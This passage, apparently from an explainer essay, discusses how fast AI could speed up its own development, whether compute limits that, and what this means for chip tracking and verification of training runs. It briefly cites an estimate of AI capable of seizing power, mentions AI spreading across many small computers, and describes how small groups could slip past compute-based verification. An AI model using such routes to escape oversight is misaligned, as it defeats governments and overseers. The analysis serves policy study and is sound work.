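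That figure applies when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, research input grows a third as fast as labour, because labour's share is one third, and r falls to about 0.32. Each doubling of efficiency would then take more than four times as long as the last. In the worked example, an eightfold gain would take about a year and a half, and a 16-fold gain about seven years. The same correction would bring all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for AI below 1.

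The result depends heavily on the weight given to compute. Greenblatt guesses that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which gives compute a weight of only 0.4. He also estimates that each year algorithms improve three- to fourfold, compute grows fourfold and useful labour grows 1.6-fold. With these inputs, Ho and Whitfill's method gives an r of about 0.9 after the correction. This is so close to the threshold that a small error in any input could change the outcome, and Greenblatt puts the chance that a self-sustaining acceleration is feasible at roughly 50%.

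Ho and Whitfill do not trust any of these estimates much. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other areas, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which owe much to research on image recognition, and counting staff and compute at one company leaves out academic work. The underlying model also comes from studies of whole economies, in which inputs grow by a few percent a year. It doesn't limit how many people can work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes.

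In one proposed experiment, a funder would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the useful algorithms each group finds. This would directly measure how far limited compute slows the discovery of algorithms. A second experiment would train old and new algorithms on the same data to see how much progress comes from better data. A third would test how often methods that work in small runs still work in large ones, which would help show whether a small group could find the algorithm that Byrnes expects. But a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as a leading training run, which few organisations can afford.

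Takeoff could have bottlenecks other than hardware. Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell on the difficulty of dividing work among millions of AI researchers and then combining their results. If some discoveries have to follow others, adding researchers can't make up for a lack of time.

### Gains that depend on larger computers

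If better algorithms mostly help at larger scale, progress will slow whenever compute stops growing. The number field sieve, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule all became more valuable as people used more compute. Go programs could play well with almost no search only after large networks were practical to train. These examples are the strongest evidence for a slower takeoff, because continued growth in compute depends on chip factories and power stations that take years to build.

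The record also contains clear exceptions. Knuth's clause-learning solver was much better than his backtracking solver on a computer from 1999, and Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of the mid-1990s. Planning companies could have used better cutting planes more than a decade before they did. In these cases, existing hardware could already run a much better program. But finding such a program may still require faster machines, as it did for Stockfish's developers.

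Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much algorithmic progress would have occurred without growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic progress made language model training about 21,400 times more efficient at the scale of the leading training runs, but only 155 times more efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and nearly all of the gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

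The true dependence on scale may be stronger. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites later studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and another found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also seems to work poorly in small models, because a model must sometimes succeed for training to reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how the gain from this method changes with scale, although the method may be the most important recent advance.

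These results could be evidence either against or for a fast takeoff. If past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, future progress at fixed compute will probably be slower too. But past progress at small scale may be a poor guide to what researchers could find at much larger scale. If growth in compute stopped only after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, AI researchers might find many algorithms that had been useless at 10²⁷ FLOP.

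Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy shows how fast takeoff could be even if progress continues to depend on compute. He defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of intellectual work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. His best guess is that training the second takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

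Effective compute grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. In a simple version of the model without AI assistance, these add about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. When AI also helps with research and chip design, takeoff lasts about five years under the best-guess inputs. Across many combinations of inputs, the median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

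In Davidson's model, takeoff is faster if general AI needs less compute. A low requirement limits the size of the gap between partial and full automation. It also means developers are still using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can quickly expand their computing power by buying or renting more. This partly supports the fear of an overhang, even without a sudden discovery. But Davidson assumes that developers reach general AI by improving and enlarging today's systems, so the model does not cover the new kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects.

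Greenblatt and Mallen consider what would happen if AI had to expand chip production before it became dangerous. Companies would have to sell AI services on a huge scale to pay for new factories, which would show everyone how powerful AI had become. Countries with essential suppliers, such as the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based, would gain a say in how companies used AI. But if AI outperforms the best human experts before 2040, Greenblatt thinks there is about a 60% chance that developers will build AI capable of seizing power without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold.

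### What AI already contributes to AI research

Most of these inputs were hypothetical until recently, but companies now publish some of them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less in total than people. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a lot.

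The agents are much better at some research tasks than at others. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that agents working without help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models. Writing that code is directly relevant to the compute needed to run AI.

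Choosing what to investigate may be harder to automate than carrying out an experiment. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. Anthropic tested judgement more directly by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice matched or beat the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The same article reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven.

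These inputs have grown much faster than the overall pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic thought AI was significantly speeding up its research but did not believe it had doubled the speed. If research went twice as fast as the threefold yearly rate implies, a 30,000-fold reduction would still take 4.7 years.

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures allow a rough check on the bottleneck argument, although they come from different companies. If an agent's working day were as productive as a researcher's, 3.1 agent days for every human day would raise total labour 4.1-fold. Research would then go 1.6 times as fast with Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour, or 2.3 times as fast with Greenblatt's weight of 0.6. Anthropic's estimate fits the lower figure better, but that may be because an agent's day is much less productive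 than a person's. Nobody has published a measurement of how much faster efficiency improves when AI labour doubles and compute stays the same, which would settle the question.

OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes others. Anthropic similarly describes full self-improvement as a process in which compute is the only remaining limit on speed (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). If both companies are right, progress could be fast but still depend on who controls the largest clusters.

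### What a small compute requirement would mean for policy

Large training runs need large data centres, which governments can find and inspect, and many proposals to govern AI rely on this. The next table gives the number of H100s that would complete a training run in 30 days if each chip did 10¹⁵ FLOP/s throughout. Real runs use chips less efficiently and might need two or three times as many.

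| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving compared with 10²⁶ | H100s for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | none | 39,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 100-fold | 390 |
| 10²³ | 1,000-fold | 39 |
| 3 × 10²¹ | about 30,000-fold | 1 |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how governments could check that nobody was secretly carrying out a large training run. They suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors may miss a hidden data centre. Inspectors would count the chips at known sites, install cameras and compare the owners' records of computing work with the chip hours available. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can serve users but can't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run.

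Scher and Thiergart already consider small sites a problem, because a government could split one training run among many of them. Their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips. A group that needed only ten H100s, as Byrnes expects, would use a five-hundredth of that, and limits on connections between larger groups of chips would not affect it. A group that used gaming cards might not own any chips that count as AI chips under the rules. Scher and Thiergart call algorithmic progress one of the core difficulties for verification, and a jump as large as the low-compute view requires would defeat most methods that depend on the size of a training run.

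Gradual algorithmic progress would weaken limits on training compute more slowly. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and ban much research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, developers could train it within the limit after 4.2 years at that rate. If efficiency instead doubles every 13 months, as Forethought estimates for fixed compute, they would need about seven years. Without another change as large as the Transformer, they might need much longer. The limit would then be more effective than its supporters assumed, and a ban on research would be less necessary.

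The opposite policy, letting compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic research, looks worse on the same evidence. *AI 2040*, a plan that Forethought cites, would allow training runs to grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. At that scale, even a badly written version of a much better algorithm could clearly beat the existing one, so researchers would find the improvement hard to overlook. A pause in large training runs that let chips accumulate would carry a similar risk, since any algorithm discovered later could run on more hardware.

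Restrictions on the largest models can also shift compute to other research. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced security rules that made it harder to work with its Astra model. The following week, reinforcement-learning compute for models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. If the next important algorithm shows its advantage in small experiments, a rule that moves chips from large models to small ones could help researchers find it sooner.

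Large data centres would still matter if someone discovered how to train general AI with little compute, because a million AIs are much more powerful than one. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, a million AIs working at human speed would need about 100,000 H100s. Governments that tracked such clusters could not prevent a small group from training general AI, but they could make it harder for the group to run many copies. Tracking would help less if a few copies were enough to do serious harm, or if the AI could spread across many small computers.

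Forethought recommends monitoring research as well as hardware in case AI speeds up its own development. Companies would measure how quickly their software was improving, test whether new models could automate research, and share the results with trusted outsiders. They would also agree in advance not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent rate, without stronger safeguards. Scher and Thiergart add interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which can reveal a secret project even if it uses little compute. These measures suit a few large companies with many employees. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could train general AI once the algorithm is public, governments would have to act before it is published.
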